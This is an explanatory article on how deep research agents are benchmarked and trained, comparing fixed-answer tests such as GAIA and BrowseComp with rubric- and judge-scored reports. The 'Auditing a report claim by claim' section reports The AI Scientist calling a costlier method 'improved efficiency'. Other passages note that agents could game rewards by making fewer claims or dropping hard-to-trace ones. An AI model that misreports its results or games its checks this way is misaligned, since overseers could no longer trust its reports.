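# Evaluating deep research agents: from single checkable answers to open-ended reports

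## Finding an answer and writing a report

A deep research agent is a language model that plans an investigation, searches the web over many steps, reads the pages it finds and writes up a result. The result may be a single name or number, or a long report with a source for each claim. Developers at first tested and trained these agents mostly on questions with short answers, because they could quickly check each reply against a known answer. But companies promise reports from their commercial products, and a report can't be checked against a single correct answer.

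### The agent's loop

In *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) says Google's agent begins by writing a multi-step plan, which the user can change or approve. Google says this step breaks a complex request into smaller sub-tasks. The agent then queries a search engine, gets back a list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and opens the pages that look useful. It uses what it reads to form the next query. After several rounds, it stops searching and writes the report.

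A long run produces more text than a model can use well at once, so many agents also take notes. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts this "memory management" (storing findings, updating them and discarding some) as one of four parts of the loop, along with planning, gathering information and writing the answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's interactions with the outside world to three actions, which are searching, fetching a page and stopping. Researchers call the full record of searches, page reads, reasoning and output a trace.

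*Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's launch announcement for its agent, came with two traces. In one, the agent had to look through conference papers that the journal *Scientific Reports* published in 2012, find the one that never mentions plasmons, and name the nano-compound it studies. The agent searched, ran into what seemed to be a blocked page, looked for a cached copy, worked out which scientific meeting the papers came from and went through candidate titles. In the other, a researcher wanted an explanation of how glassy polymers absorb mixtures of gases, with equations and an account of why prediction is hard. The agent again spent most of the run searching and opening pages, but near the end it also chose which sources to rely on, laid out sections and settled on symbols for the equations.

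### Two tasks on one subject

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a well-known set of 466 short questions for AI assistants, each written to have exactly one correct answer. One question concerns a clinical trial of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in people with acne, which ran from January to May 2018. The agent must report how many patients the trial actually enrolled, according to the NIH website (the answer is 90).

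Now suppose a dermatologist asks how good the evidence is that *H. pylori* infection makes acne worse, and whether it is worth testing patients for it. She wants a few pages, with sources. The trial of 90 patients is now one piece of evidence among others. The agent has to decide which other studies to include, how much a trial of that size can show, and what to say where the findings conflict. It also has to decide when it has read enough, whereas on the first task it can stop once it has found the right entry and read off the number. Two careful specialists could write quite different reports for her that are both good, and a report could be bad even though every sentence in it is true, because it leaves out the most important study.

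The first question is a fixed-answer task: a research question with one short correct answer that the tester knows. The dermatologist's request is a report task, which calls for a long, cited synthesis and has no single correct output. Many researchers call the first kind of work deep search and the second deep research. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction, and give both kinds of agent the same three actions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, add that a tester makes a search task harder by chaining sub-questions together, while the sub-questions of a research task must all serve one goal. The scope of a research task is also difficult to set, because a task that is too broad gives the agent no boundary to work within and one that is too narrow becomes a checklist.

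Wang and colleagues built 500 open-ended research tasks out of simple factual questions that Wikipedia can answer. A language model researched each question, then posed a harder one based on material it had found but not yet used, and repeated this for an average of about 14 rounds. One starting question was what the first mission to the moon was called. The seemingly fixed answer depends on whether a fly-by, a crash landing or a soft landing counts, or only a landing with people aboard, and much of the resulting research task grew out of that ambiguity.

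GAIA, by contrast, removes ambiguity from its questions. Two further people answered each draft question independently, and the team repaired or dropped any question on which the answers disagreed. 68% of the drafts needed no changes, and each question took about two hours. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra detail makes some questions sound unnatural. They write that a real user would ask an under-specified question, and that a useful assistant would cite its sources or keep to the most trustworthy one. They left both behaviours for later because they judged them hard to grade factually.

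Companies and researchers use "deep search" and "deep research" loosely. xAI named its product DeepSearch, but *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists it among deep research agents, which the paper defines by their analytical reports. In *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), deep research can end in either a concise answer or a cited report. Shi and colleagues treat short-answer search as the first phase of deep research. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, object to defining deep research by its long output and instead define it by how many concepts the search must branch across. They have a point, since a very broad search can end in a short list and a long report can rest on three web pages. For grading, though, what a tester can check depends on the form of the output,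 so "fixed-answer task" and "report task" are the safer terms.

### What "deterministic" covers

Fixed-answer tasks are deterministic only in the sense that the correct answer stays the same; an agent's runs can still differ. A language model samples each word from a set of probabilities, search results change, pages time out, and one different query early on can change the rest of the run. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero does not remove this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared ten runs of each agent under identical settings and found that success rates still varied at temperature zero, in some cases more than at higher temperatures. The causes are in the systems that run the model, such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers group requests.

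A score from a single run can mislead, even when every question has an answer key, because an agent may answer a question correctly on one try and fail on the next. How much this matters depends on the agent and the questions. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents GAIA questions 64 times each and separated the variation in scores caused by differences in question difficulty from the variation between tries at the same question. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly, and about 70% of the variation was between tries. For GPT-5, which answered 44.2% correctly on the same level, that share was about 37%.

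Marking sometimes requires judgment too. GAIA's scoring program standardizes the format of a reply and looks for a near-exact match. Mustahsan and colleagues instead used another language model, o4-mini, to judge whether each reply agreed with the reference answer. This is a sensible way to accept "ninety participants" for "90", but the model can make mistakes, even though people think of the test as objective. Its task is at least a small one, because it is given the correct answer.

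Reports also vary between runs, and that variation is harder to interpret. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes a small trial that gave the same prompt repeatedly to the research products of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Even for the most consistent product, roughly 70% of the cited references changed between any two runs. If an agent answers 90 in one run and 112 in another, at least one answer is wrong. But two reports with mostly different references may both be sound, or one may have missed the best studies, and the count of changed references doesn't show which.

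### Learning from scored attempts

Developers use the same scores to train agents through reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do or write next. The policy makes several attempts at each question, each running from the first search to the final answer. Each attempt gets a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices in attempts with higher rewards more likely. OpenAI credits this kind of training, on hard browsing and reasoning problems, with teaching its agent to plan a search and to backtrack when a search fails.

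Fixed-answer tasks suit the method well because, as Li and colleagues point out, the developer needs no expert demonstration of good research, only the question, the correct answer and a reliable way to check the model's answer against it. Most developers still start with a small set of worked examples so that the model learns to call its tools properly. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the output against a known answer or a test. In the simplest version, a match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Each run gets a single reward, so an attempt that reaches 90 by a lucky guess earns as much as one that found the trial's entry and read it.

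A reward of 1 says little by itself, since the question may have been easy. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems, deals with this by comparing attempts at the same question. The policy makes a group of attempts, and the algorithm gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

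If the policy tries the acne question eight times and gets it right twice, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the words and searches in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, but limits how far one update can move the model. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

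This arithmetic needs only a score for each attempt, which a grader can give a report even when there is no correct answer to check it against. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Four reports with scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.52 and 0.54 get advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A gap of a few hundredths, which may only reflect the grader's inconsistency, therefore pushes the model about as hard as the gap between right and wrong did in the acne example.

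### Judges and rubrics

The grader is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers often call it a verifier when its grades serve as the training reward. Mialon and colleagues were wary of such judges in 2023, partly because of subtle biases such as favoring the first option. But human experts are slow and expensive, and training requires thousands of grades.

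To make the judge's task more definite, developers give it a rubric: a weighted list of criteria, usually written for one question. The judge decides for each criterion whether the report meets it. A common scoring rule is:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the positive weights

Some weights can be negative, for faults. A small rubric for the dermatologist's question might look like this, with two imaginary reports.

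| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates studies that found a correlation from studies that treated the infection | +5 | met | met |
| Gives the number of patients in the main studies | +3 | not met | met |
| States as settled fact that the infection causes acne | −4 | not met | met |
| Score | | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 | (5 + 3 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.5 |

Report B contains more information and scores lower, because of one overclaim.

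The first two lines are presence criteria, which a report meets by including something. The rubric's writer could rewrite the third as an absence criterion, "does not state as settled fact that the infection causes acne", with a weight of +4. The positive weights then add up to 12. Report A scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, and Report B scores 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67, so Report A still ranks higher. But a blank page, which scored 0 under the first version, now scores 4 ÷ 12, or about 0.33, because it meets the absence criterion.

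Rubrics in actual use are longer. Wang and colleagues give the criteria for each task weights that add up to one, with no negative weights. They split each criterion into yes-or-no checkpoints, about 105 per task on average, and multiply its weight by the share of its checkpoints that the report satisfies. They also want the checkpoints to be concrete. For a question about a film, for example, the report has to include criticism of a particular feature of the ending, not just criticism in general. With checkpoints this detailed, the judge is again matching small fixed answers, and the score depends a lot on who chose them.

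### From GAIA to report-trained agents

GAIA appeared in November 2023, when people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Google released its Deep Research product on 11 December 2024, OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025, and Huang and colleagues date Perplexity's version to the same month. The tests lagged behind these products. OpenAI promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" and had experts rate some longer work internally, but the public benchmark results in its announcement came from GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of multiple-choice and short-answer questions. BrowseComp, released in April 2025, was harder but also tested short answers.

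Many benchmarks for reports appeared from mid-2025, and DeepResearch Bench, released in June, was one of the early ones. Training on reports followed. In November 2025, DR Tulu was openly released, an agent its developers had trained using rubric scores as the reward. By August 2026, Wang and colleagues could compare their benchmark with fifteen others for deep research, all from 2025 or 2026.

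## Why a report is harder to check in principle

A grader with the answer key can quickly confirm that the acne trial had 90 patients, however long the agent searched for that number. The grader has no equally quick way to check the dermatologist's report. Some of the difficulty comes from weak graders, and better models may remove it. The rest comes from the task and would remain even with a very good grader.

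### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the difference in effort between solving a problem and checking a solution the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes many tries to solve and almost no time to check. Solving a BrowseComp question can mean visiting hundreds of websites, but someone with a proposed answer can search directly for whether it fits the question. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and an essay, in Wei's example, may take longer to fact-check than to write. A research agent widens this last gap because it can write in minutes what a person needs hours to check.

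Checking is easier when someone has done part of the research in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases does the same for a program. Sometimes the preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a marker with a list of famous ones still has to look up anyone who isn't on it.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Fixed-answer tasks have the first four but lack the fifth, because a single reply is either right or wrong, though a developer can average over many questions. Reports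 are less verifiable than they appear from this list. An LLM judge can quickly grade many of them at once, and rubric scores rank them, but the ranking is useful only if the scores track quality, and people first have to agree on what quality is.

The law generalizes from the history of AI benchmarks, which is a biased sample. As Wei notes, a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so researchers mostly chose tests that were easy to mark. The asymmetry itself doesn't depend on the law.

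### Why reports resist an answer key

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market to show how much acceptable reports can differ. One models total demand under three scenarios and tests how much the forecast depends on assumptions about income and spending. The other divides older people into groups, such as those who live alone and may need home care, and active retirees who may spend more on travel. Both answer the request. A grader using an answer key written from either report would mark down the other for omitting things the request didn't require.

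Wu and colleagues therefore judge some qualities one report at a time and others only by comparing two reports. Of their 1,099 criteria, all 669 on whether a report fulfills the request apply to single reports, while all 165 on reasoning and synthesis compare two. A comparison can show that one report is better than another, but not that either is good enough to rely on. Originality is also hard to grade because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an apparently new connection between sources may be a real insight or a fabrication, and a grader has no reference answer to check it against.

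A report can also be good in one way and bad in another. Yu and colleagues define quality by three properties: the evidence supports the report, the report is consistent across its sources, and it completes the task. They want all three together, but an agent can improve one at the expense of another. For example, it can keep every sentence well supported by writing only a few safe ones.

When a grader combines such qualities into one score, the ranking of close reports depends on the weights. Wu and colleagues give responsiveness and evidence 30% each, and insight and readability 20% each. Suppose two reports both score 80 for responsiveness and readability. The first scores 90 for evidence and 60 for insight, and the second scores 70 and 85. The first report scores higher overall, 79 to 78. If evidence and insight swap weights, the second scores higher, 79.5 to 76. Readers could reasonably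 prefer either set of weights.

Omissions are even harder to check, because nothing in the text marks what is missing. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for professional research agents, treats factuality and coverage (whether relevant information is missing) as complementary questions. A checker can test a doubtful sentence by looking for evidence against it, but has to know what else there was to find in order to show that the report leaves out nothing important.

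Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared how well LLM judges detect wrong statements and missing facts in clinical notes. Clinical notes are simpler to check than research reports, because a transcript of the consultation contains everything the note should record. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and measured how reliably a judge scored the flawed copy lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the judge's instructions or taking votes didn't make the detection of omissions usable. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two methods built this way still flagged only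 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

Part of this weakness is specific to language models, since physicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But no checker of a web report, human or model, has a transcript to compare it with. Someone has to research the question to list the facts the report could include, and then decide which missing ones matter. The presence criteria in a rubric are such a list, and they leave out any facts their writer didn't find.

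Conflicts between sources also make a report harder to check. Suppose two studies find more *H. pylori* among people with acne and three find no difference. A report that describes only the first two can pass every check of its citations. Yu and colleagues count this as a distinct error, in which an agent relies too much on sources that it found early or that were most prominent. To catch it, a checker has to know about the other three studies and judge their quality, because counting studies could also mislead. Shi and colleagues note that existing tests of logical ability mostly use puzzles and short passages, which don't show whether a model can reconcile conflicting sources over a long text.

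Claims in a report can also become outdated. For example, "the largest trial so far enrolled 90 patients" stops being true when someone publishes a larger trial. Shi and colleagues describe memory systems for agents that store both when a fact was recorded and when it was true. A grader needs the same information. Without it, the grader may penalize a report for missing a study that came out later, or accept an outdated figure because it still appears on an old page. The difficulty of a task can change too. Java and colleagues point out that a question that once took long research becomes easy when someone posts a page with the answer.

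### Whether a source exists, supports the claim and is right

Citations may help with some of this, since a checker can open each cited page and compare it with the sentence that cites it. But a "correct" citation can mean that the page exists, that it supports the claim, or that the claim is true. Some imaginary citations about the acne trial show how one of these can hold without the others.

| Claim in the report | Cited page | Does the page exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
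|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 90 patients | The trial's NIH entry | yes | yes | yes |
| The trial enrolled 112 patients | A blog post that gives 112 | yes | yes | no |
| The trial enrolled 90 patients | The NIH entry for another trial | yes | no | yes |
| The trial enrolled 90 patients | A dead link | no | cannot tell | yes |

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested citations from 14 language models. A program checked whether each link opened, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. For the leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported their claims.

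This last measure, which Onweller and colleagues call "Fact Check" and describe as factual accuracy, scores whether the cited page supports the claim. A false claim copied faithfully from a bad page therefore scores 1. A true claim scores 0 if it cites the wrong page, as does any claim the judge is unsure about. The method may also understate support, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage, including some that may be based on other sources.

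The same work gives an example of qualities trading off. As the limit on an agent's tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the support score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. A grader who checked only links and relevance would have missed the decline. This part of the work covered only two models.

Other researchers divide the checks differently. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has separate criteria for relevance and factual support, but its relevance criterion also covers whether the page supports the claim. Judges disagreed about relevance most often because of this overlap, splitting over pages that were on the right topic but had the facts wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compare each sentence with the agent's own plan, research notes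 and list of sources, and don't need to open the cited pages. This can help locate the step where a mistake entered, but a sentence may match the notes even when the notes misrepresent the page.

To find out whether a claim is true, a checker has to look beyond the cited page. CompareDR's verifier opens the cited pages and, if necessary, runs a limited search for other evidence, but only for claims that could affect the judgment. Doing this for every claim would almost mean repeating the research, and the extra pages could be wrong too.

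### Rare errors among many claims

Suppose a report makes 150 factual claims and each is 98% likely to be right. The length is plausible: the tasks that Wang and colleagues built have between 52 and 183 checkpoints each. On average, the report contains 150 × 0.02 = 3 false claims. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that the report has no errors is

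0.98^150 ≈ 0.048

or about 5%. An agent that gives one short answer with the same reliability is right 98% of the time. To write an error-free report even half the time, it would have to get each claim right about 99.5% of the time.

Real errors probably aren't independent, because an agent that misreads one study may base several claims on it. Suppose instead that the 150 claims rest on 30 sources, with five claims each, and that the agent gets each group of five either all right or all wrong. The average is still 3 false claims per report, but the chance of an error-free report rises to 0.98^30, or about 55%. The other reports average about 6.6 false claims. A reader therefore can't tell from the average number of errors alone how likely a particular report is to be error-free.

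Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. These rates are invented, but even human experts make mistakes when checking claims.

| | Number in the report | Number the checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3 | 2.7 |
| True claims | 147 | 7.35 |
| All claims | 150 | 10.05 |

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On a report with 3 false claims and 147 true ones, it would raise about ten flags on average, of which only 2.7, or 27%, would point to real errors. The share is low because errors are rare, and this result doesn't depend on independence. If the same checker marked single answers from an agent that is right half the time, about 95% of its flags would be right. For half of its flags on the report to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 2% of the true claims while still catching 90% of the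 false ones.

A person could still use this checker to find most of the errors by rechecking ten claims instead of 150. It would work less well as a training reward, because an agent that lost a point for every flag would lose most of its points for true statements, and could avoid this by making fewer claims. The calculation also leaves out omissions, because a missing study isn't one of the 150 claims.

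### Scoring the research without the writing

One response, from Java and colleagues, is to divide deep research into finding the claims that answer a query and writing a report from them, and to score only the claims. A task consists of a query, a body of documents to search and a list of correct claims, each of which may have supporting sub-claims. For example, if the query describes a material's measured properties, the claim is the material's name and the sub-claim is the paper that reports it. To count as deep research, a query must require many pieces of information, typically 20 or more, and reasoning that would take an expert over ten minutes.

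With a list of correct claims, the grader can use two standard measures:

precision = credit for the agent's claims ÷ number of claims the agent made

recall = credit for the agent's claims ÷ number of claims on the correct list

A wrong claim earns no credit, and neither does a correct claim if all its sub-claims are wrong. An agent therefore can't earn credit by remembering the name of a material and inventing a paper. Suppose the correct list has five materials and the agent names four. Three are correct, but the agent gives the wrong paper for one of them. It gets credit for two, so its precision is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and its recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is about 0.44.

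Java and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 questions, LiveDRBench, on this definition. On its materials questions, OpenAI's agent had an F1 score of 0.735 for the papers and 0.504 for the materials, but only 0.314 when it had to get both right. Their hand-graded scores closely matched those from their LLM judge. The list sets out in advance what the agent should find, which is the kind of preparation Wei recommends, so graders can also see what the agent missed.

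It works, however, because the questions have lists for answers. Java and colleagues mention policy proposals and academic surveys as typical uses of deep research, but their benchmark asks for things like materials, datasets, films and flight incidents. They made many of the questions by what they call inversion. They took a document and some facts from it, added details until only one answer fit, and asked the agent to find the document. These questions are more like GAIA's than like the dermatologist's request. Even so, the lists were incomplete, and Java and colleagues had to read all the claims from the agents they tested and add the correct ones that were missing. An agent tested later may find another correct answer that isn't on the list.

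The definition also treats the main claims as independent. In the dermatologist's report, how much one study matters depends on whether the others used better methods. Two reports could include the same ten findings and reach opposite conclusions because they weigh the findings differently. An evaluator could add a conclusion to the list of claims, such as "the evidence is too weak to justify routine testing", only if specialists agree on it, and they may not.

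Wang and colleagues still ask for an open-ended report, but take their checkpoints from what a language model, GPT-5.5, finds while researching the question. Some checkpoints are facts and others are results of analysis, such as a comparison between sources. Steps that support more of the later conclusions get more weight, and the agent under test can search in its own way. A report's completeness is still measured against what one model found. Human reviewers judged that the rubrics covered the important points in all 100 tasks they examined. This is encouraging, but reviewers face the same problem in finding gaps in a rubric as in finding gaps in a report.

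### Auditing a report claim by claim

Developers could also try to make reports easier for people to check. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an agent record which evidence supports each claim and how it reasoned from the evidence to the claim. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. In one project, it set out to make training more efficient while maintaining accuracy. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time. The system still described this as improved efficiency in its paper. The logs recorded what code it had run but not why it had interpreted the results this way, and independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

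Under the standard that Rasheed and colleagues propose, reviewers must be able to verify claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the agent's output, the cited sources and a graph. The graph connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each connection has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a supporting connection also has a strength between 0 and 1. The standard has four measures:

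- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace all the way back to sources.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim strongly enough.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts among the retrieved sources that the agent reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

The time needed to check each claim matters a great deal for long reports. An expert needs five hours to check 150 claims at two minutes each, but only 75 minutes at 30 seconds each. Whether 75 minutes would meet the standard depends on what it is compared with. It may be longer than an agent takes to write the report, but it is much shorter than a person would take to do the research, which seems to be the comparison Rasheed and colleagues have in mind.

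They also respond to several objections. They argue convincingly that better models won't make the graph unnecessary, because a reader needs to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct. Their answer on cost is weaker, because they cite work in which graphs made agents cheaper or better at solving tasks, which is little evidence about the cost of auditing reports. They don't test the standard in an experiment. In their worked example, which has four sources and three claims, explicit reasoning raises provenance coverage from 0.33 to 1, but they constructed the example to illustrate the idea.

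Other researchers have built similar systems for narrower tasks. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) lets a reviewer trace an agent's claim in a coding or data-analysis session back to the files, commands and tests behind it. A program copies the record of the session, but a language model interprets that record to build the graph, so the graph can be wrong and the reviewer also needs the original record. The paper's two case studies show how the system works, but not whether it makes reviewers faster or more accurate. *VeriGraph* (2026) defines an audit as tracing final claims back to raw data. This suits data analysis, where the agent starts from a known dataset. On the web, the trail usually ends at a page that somebody wrote, which may be mistaken.

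With a good graph, the dermatologist could see that a citation doesn't support its sentence, or that two studies the agent read conflict. The graph wouldn't show that a study reported the wrong numbers, or that the agent never found the most important study. The agent could also raise its provenance coverage by leaving out the claims that are hardest to trace.

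## What benchmarks of answers and of reports measure

BrowseComp is the best-known test of whether agents can find short answers on the open web. Jason Wei, who proposed the verifier's law, built it with colleagues at OpenAI. The best models now answer over 90% of its 1,266 questions correctly. The main benchmarks for reports are newer, and their builders disagree on what to measure.

### From an answer back to a question

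BrowseComp's writers started each question from its answer. *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on another question benchmark, says that a writer picked a fact and added clues until only that fact fit all of them. The writer then made sure that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the team also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's research agent couldn't solve the questions.

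A writer who started from the acne trial might ask how many people enrolled in a study that lasted less than five months, concerned a stomach bacterium and recruited patients with a skin disease. Each clue alone fits many studies, so finding the right one takes a long search.

The weakness of this method is that the writer knows the answer fits the clues but doesn't know whether other answers do too. For *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark of the same type, annotators had several AI agents answer 404 difficult questions and then checked whether any alternative answers also satisfied the clues. They dropped 115 questions, or 28%, as ambiguous. Different people wrote the questions in the original benchmark, so its rate may differ, but guaranteeing a single correct answer clearly takes work.

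An LLM judge marks the replies by comparing each one with the answer key. The key lists no supporting web pages, so Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to add them in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to find evidence for every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the results. Of the 1,266 questions, 830 remained. The model produced no usable evidence for 124, a program couldn't download all the pages for another 137, and 175 failed the human check, mostly because the students couldn't find enough evidence with reasonable effort. The answers to the excluded questions may still be right, but if some are wrong, or the pages behind them have disappeared, the highest score an agent can earn by research is below 100%.

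Chen and colleagues also replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which let them change the search engine while keeping the model the same. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with keyword search and 70.1% with a newer engine that matches text by meaning. GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. These models are old now, but the comparison shows that a BrowseComp score depends on both the search tool and the model.

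People find BrowseComp questions very hard. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that people solved 30% of them when they used only web search and had to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up.

### Scores above 90%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's 2026 launch announcement for that model, gives these BrowseComp scores, each the best at any effort setting:

| Model | BrowseComp score |
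|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |

The top three are too close to rank with confidence. If the questions are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score of 91.5% is √(0.915 × 0.085 ÷ 1,266), or about 0.8 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra answered about 14 more questions correctly than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Leaked answers can also affect scores. Anthropic corrected one score for its Claude Opus 4.6 model from 86.81% to 86.57% after an improved detection program flagged 11 questions that agents had solved in unintended ways. When the company removed the leaks and ran those questions again, eight of the answers were still correct. The leaks that the program detected therefore had little effect on this score.

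An agent's memory matters much more. *LiveBrowseComp* tested six models on BrowseComp without search tools, leniently counting a question as solved if any of four tries was right. The models solved between 20.4% and 44.5% of the questions. They hadn't necessarily seen the questions before, since training on enough text about a subject may also supply the answer.

In another experiment, the models could search, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the correct answer. The average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents guess first and search to confirm the guess, then abandon correct guesses when they find no support for them. That seems plausible, since more than half of the agents' queries came from their own ideas and not from pages they had read. But a lower score doesn't always mean worse behavior,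 because an agent that declines to answer for lack of evidence also loses the point, and a reader would probably prefer that to an unsupported claim.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 new questions to keep models from answering from memory, each depending on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, all eleven models in the main test scored between 14 and 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, while DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven, came sixth on the new questions. People solved 31% of the new questions, almost the same as for BrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem to be harder. None of the models that now score above 90% on BrowseComp were tested, so it isn't clear how much memory contributes to the newest scores.

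A high BrowseComp score is still relevant to reports. An agent that can find a page from a few indirect clues is unlikely to miss the acne trial if it has a reason to look for it. But BrowseComp's writers decide what the agent should look for, while the dermatologist leaves that to the agent. BrowseComp can hardly distinguish Claude Opus 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol any more, with only 0.4 points between them, but their reports still differ a lot. On *DRBench Pro*, which measures how much of a subject a report covers, Claude Opus 5 scores 57.04% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47.80%. The two scales aren't comparable, so 57% on DRBench Pro isn't necessarily a worse performance than 91% on BrowseComp.

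### One report against another

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. The team selected them from tasks proposed by specialists with more than five years' experience. Real queries to a chatbot with web search determined only how many tasks each topic would get. The team collected 96,147 of these queries, and a language model picked out 44,019 that called for deep research and sorted them into 22 topics.

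Du and colleagues call their measure of report quality RACE. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first decides how much four qualities should count for the task. These are comprehensiveness, insight, following the instructions and readability. The judge then writes weighted criteria for each quality and reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task, scoring both on every criterion. A program adds up the weighted scores to get a total for each report, and then calculates:

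RACE score = report's total ÷ (report's total + reference report's total)

Du and colleagues included a reference because judges who saw one report at a time tended to give everything a high score. Here are some invented totals on a scale of 0 to 10:

| Report's total | Reference's total | RACE score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.33 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50 |

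A score of 0.5 therefore means the judge rated the report and the reference equally, whether both were good or both were bad. A score of 0.33 means the report got half of the reference's total. Even a perfect report can't score above 0.56 if the reference gets 8 out of 10, so the scale has little room for agents that are better than the reference.

The reference reports came from the April 2025 version of Google's Deep Research. In the first results, which multiply scores by 100, Google's agent led with 48.88, followed by OpenAI's with 46.98, Perplexity's with 42.25 and Grok's with 40.24. Google's score is close to the 50 one would expect from an agent compared with its own earlier reports. OpenAI's score means its reports earned roughly 89% of the reference's total (46.98 ÷ 53.02). These results are for products from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current agents. Developers have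 continued to use RACE to compare new systems, as in *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026).

Du and colleagues compared RACE with expert ratings on the 50 Chinese tasks. When an expert preferred one of two reports, RACE scored the same one higher 71.3% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time. Without the reference report, RACE's agreement with experts fell to 66.6%. Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE and expert scores, but this compares the average scores of only four agents. Simply asking the judge for a score produced a correlation of 0.989, even though those scores matched expert preferences on only 58.9% of pairs.

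### Counting supported links

DeepResearch Bench has a separate measure for citations, called FACT. An LLM pairs each linked statement in the report with its URL. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, it keeps one. A program fetches the text of each page, and the LLM decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT then computes citation accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the page supports the statement, and "effective citations", which is the average number of supported pairs per task.

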